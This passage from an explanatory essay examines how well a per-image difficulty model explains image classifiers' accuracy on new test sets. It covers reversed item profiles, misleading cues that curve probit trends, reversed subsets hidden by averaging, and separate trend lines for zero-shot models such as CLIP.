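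Under the difficulty model, every profile should rise as overall accuracy increases. Some profiles can rise at lower overall accuracy than others, but no two can cross. With a spread of 3, each profile should rise quickly. If a model with 70% overall accuracy has an even chance of classifying an image correctly, a model with 58% should have a 16% chance, and a model with 80% should have an 84% chance.

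Kaplun and colleagues found that models don't all find the same images hard. Some images are harder than average for weak models and easier than average for strong ones, so their profiles cross those of other images. Giving each image its own discrimination parameter can account for this mild departure. On other images, accuracy falls over part of the range as models improve, which no positive discrimination can produce. One such image, labeled "Dalmatian", shows a Dalmatian with a soccer ball. Weak models don't detect the ball and get the label right, while better models detect it and get the label wrong.

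Ambiguous labels cause only some of the falling profiles. To show this, Kaplun and colleagues built a test set called CIFAR-10-Neg from CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes. They kept only images that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly, which removes most wrong labels. From each class they then chose the 100 images whose profiles fell the most for ResNet-18. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these 1,000 images drops by about 20 points. DenseNet-121 showed the same pattern, although it wasn't used to choose the images.

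The weakest model in the 2019 study scored 83.3% on CIFAR-10, so the measured reversal occurs only at accuracies lower than any used for the original trend line. A model at different stages of training may also differ from finished models of varying quality.

Kaplun and colleagues report that a significant fraction of the images in standard test sets have profiles that fall noticeably. They add up the declines in a profile and count the image if the total exceeds 0.1. Their ImageNet profiles come from ten runs per architecture, so a single run that changes its answer can lower a profile by 0.1. Some images may therefore pass the threshold by chance. Pretraining on ImageNet removed almost all the falling profiles on CIFAR-10.

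A moderate number of reversed images would hardly show in a trend line. If a new test set follows the uniform probit drop of 0.48, new accuracy rises from 41% to 64% as original accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, a gain of 23 points. Replacing a tenth of the images with ones like those in CIFAR-10-Neg, on which accuracy falls by 20 points over the same range, still leaves a gain of 19 points (0.9 × 23 − 0.1 × 20). The trend would be flat only if more than half the images were reversed.

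### Misleading cues and curved trends

Reversed images have a larger effect when they share a cause and the new test set has many more of them. Liang and colleagues created these conditions by testing classifiers on more exceptions to a misleading cue, such as an indoor background for cats. The difficulty model also predicts a curved trend on ordinary axes, so they replotted their accuracies on probit axes. The trends became straight for datasets without a misleading cue but stayed curved for datasets with one.

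A controlled experiment supports the idea that the cue causes the trend to curve. Classifiers had to separate air from land using pictures of birds, planes, horses and cars, and could take a shortcut by checking whether the picture showed an animal or a vehicle. Liang and colleagues changed only how closely this cue matched the right answer, keeping the total number of training images, the number in each class and the number of animals and vehicles fixed. The trend curved more when the match was closer.

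An example with invented numbers shows why the probit transform doesn't help. As in the experiments, the original test set has 90% common images and 10% exceptions, and the new one has 50% of each. The weakest of three classifiers guesses, the middle one has learned a cue that helps on the common images and hurts on the exceptions, and the best one has partly learned to ignore that cue.

| Classifier | Common images | Exceptions | Original test set | New test set | Straight probit line |
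|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Middle | 80% | 30% | 75.0% | 55.0% | 64.5% |
| Best | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The last column shows the line through the weakest and best classifiers, and the middle classifier lies almost ten points below it. The exceptions become harder as a classifier learns the cue and easier as it learns to ignore the cue, so they have no fixed difficulty.

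In the experiments, the classifiers still fell close to a single curve, and architecture, training time and methods designed to resist dataset shift made little difference. Original accuracy therefore still predicted new accuracy, even though the difficulty model was wrong about the curve's shape.

The same experiments show a limit to agreement as evidence. Some researchers predict a model's accuracy on unlabeled images from how often pairs of models agree on them. Liang and colleagues found that this worked almost perfectly without a misleading cue but overestimated accuracy with one, because the classifiers all relied on the cue and made the same mistakes. High agreement can mean that some images are hard in themselves, or that all the models learned the same shortcut. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy after a dataset shift, similarly reports that the methods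 failed when groups of images came with strong misleading cues, but not when the groups were ordinary object categories.

### Reversed trends hidden in the average

Liang and colleagues knew which cue would mislead their classifiers. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for reversed examples without knowing the cause. For each of several datasets, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which new examples each one got right. They then used an optimization procedure to search for the subset of new examples on which better models did worst, and measured the result on models not used in the search.

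The table shows the share of all the new examples that fall in the largest subset on which original and new accuracy had a correlation of −0.3 or lower across models.

| Task | New data | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, disease or no finding | Another hospital system | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | Other demographic groups | 47% |
| Tumor slides | One unfamiliar hospital | 41% |
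| Everyday objects | Another photo collection | 30% |
| Tumor slides | A different unfamiliar hospital | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | Another camera location | 25% |
| Objects in several artistic styles | Sketches | 6% |

With all examples included, the trend was positive on every dataset. For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the subset.

Difficulty alone can't explain these subsets. If all models shared one difficulty scale, a more skilled model would have a better chance on every image, so no choice of images should produce a negative trend in models that the search did not use. The examples that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, as expected of images too hard for everyone. The reversed examples are a separate group. Among the wildlife photographs, they included partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, while the excluded images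 looked more like the training data, with animals centered in the frame in daylight.

These percentages, however, are the sizes of the largest subsets that a deliberate search could find, and randomly chosen subsets kept the positive trend. A correlation of −0.3 is also weak, since original accuracy accounts for only 9% of the variation in accuracy on the subset. Correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls rather than how far, so accuracy on the reversed 77% of X-rays may fall only slightly as models improve, while accuracy on the other 23% rises enough to outweigh it. The reversal changed in strength but did not disappear when Salaudeen and colleagues searched for subsets with one family of architectures and tested them on another.

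These datasets involve new hospitals, cameras and artistic styles, where a cue that worked in training can easily stop working. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are careful copies of old test sets, so the range from 6% to 77% is weak evidence about how many of their images are reversed. The small spread of models around their trend lines isn't conclusive either, because accuracy is an average and can stay near the line even when many images are reversed.

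### Separate lines for different groups of models

All the exceptions so far involve models that learned from the same data. Models that learned from other data can form their own trend line. ImageNet networks do this on CIFAR-10, and CLIP lies above the usual line on ImageNetV2. CLIP is a zero-shot classifier, which can label images by comparing them with the written class names, without training on the benchmark's images.

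Test theorists say that a question shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group of people than for another group of the same ability. A word problem about cricket, for example, may be harder for American pupils than for equally able British ones. If one form of an exam has more cricket questions than another, the two groups need different tables for converting scores between the forms.

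The difficulty model can represent this if each image has a separate difficulty for each group of models. With a spread of 3, the usual probit drop of 0.35 on ImageNetV2 corresponds to a rise of 1.11 in mean difficulty, and CLIP's drop of about 0.18 corresponds to a rise of 0.57. By this measure, about half of the new images' extra difficulty affects CLIP too, and the rest affects only the usual ImageNet networks.

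Two groups of models can disagree about which images are hard and still fall on the same line. Suppose one group finds cluttered scenes hard and the other finds unusual poses hard. If mean difficulty rises by the same amount for both groups, and the spread of difficulty within each test set is the same for both, their lines have the same slope and intercept. So a shared trend line doesn't prove that models rank examples by difficulty in the same order, though separate lines do show that the dataset shift affects the groups differently.

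Mania and Sra guessed in 2021 that CLIP succeeds on ImageNetV2 because it makes different mistakes from earlier models, but they left the analysis to later work. The results of Salaudeen and colleagues fit this guess. They tested zero-shot vision-language models on the subsets chosen to reverse the trend for other models, and the trend was still strongly positive, with correlations from 0.62 on the everyday objects to 1.00 on the tumor slides. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that zero-shot models are immune to misleading cues. These models were not deliberately trained on either the original or the new images, but they may have seen some of them before, since many of the datasets are public.

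*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compares how difficult the same questions are for language models in English and in other languages, after correcting for overall differences between the languages. On average, 48.3% of the math problems and 31.8% of the exam questions changed significantly in relative difficulty. The share was highest for Swahili, at 69% of exam questions. Across both benchmarks, the average change was enough to move a model's chance of success on a question by about 22 percentage points. This shows that a question's relative difficulty can depend heavily on what models have learned, even when its content is unchanged. It doesn't directly show how often relative difficulty differs between two groups of models, because the comparison varies the language and keeps the models the same.
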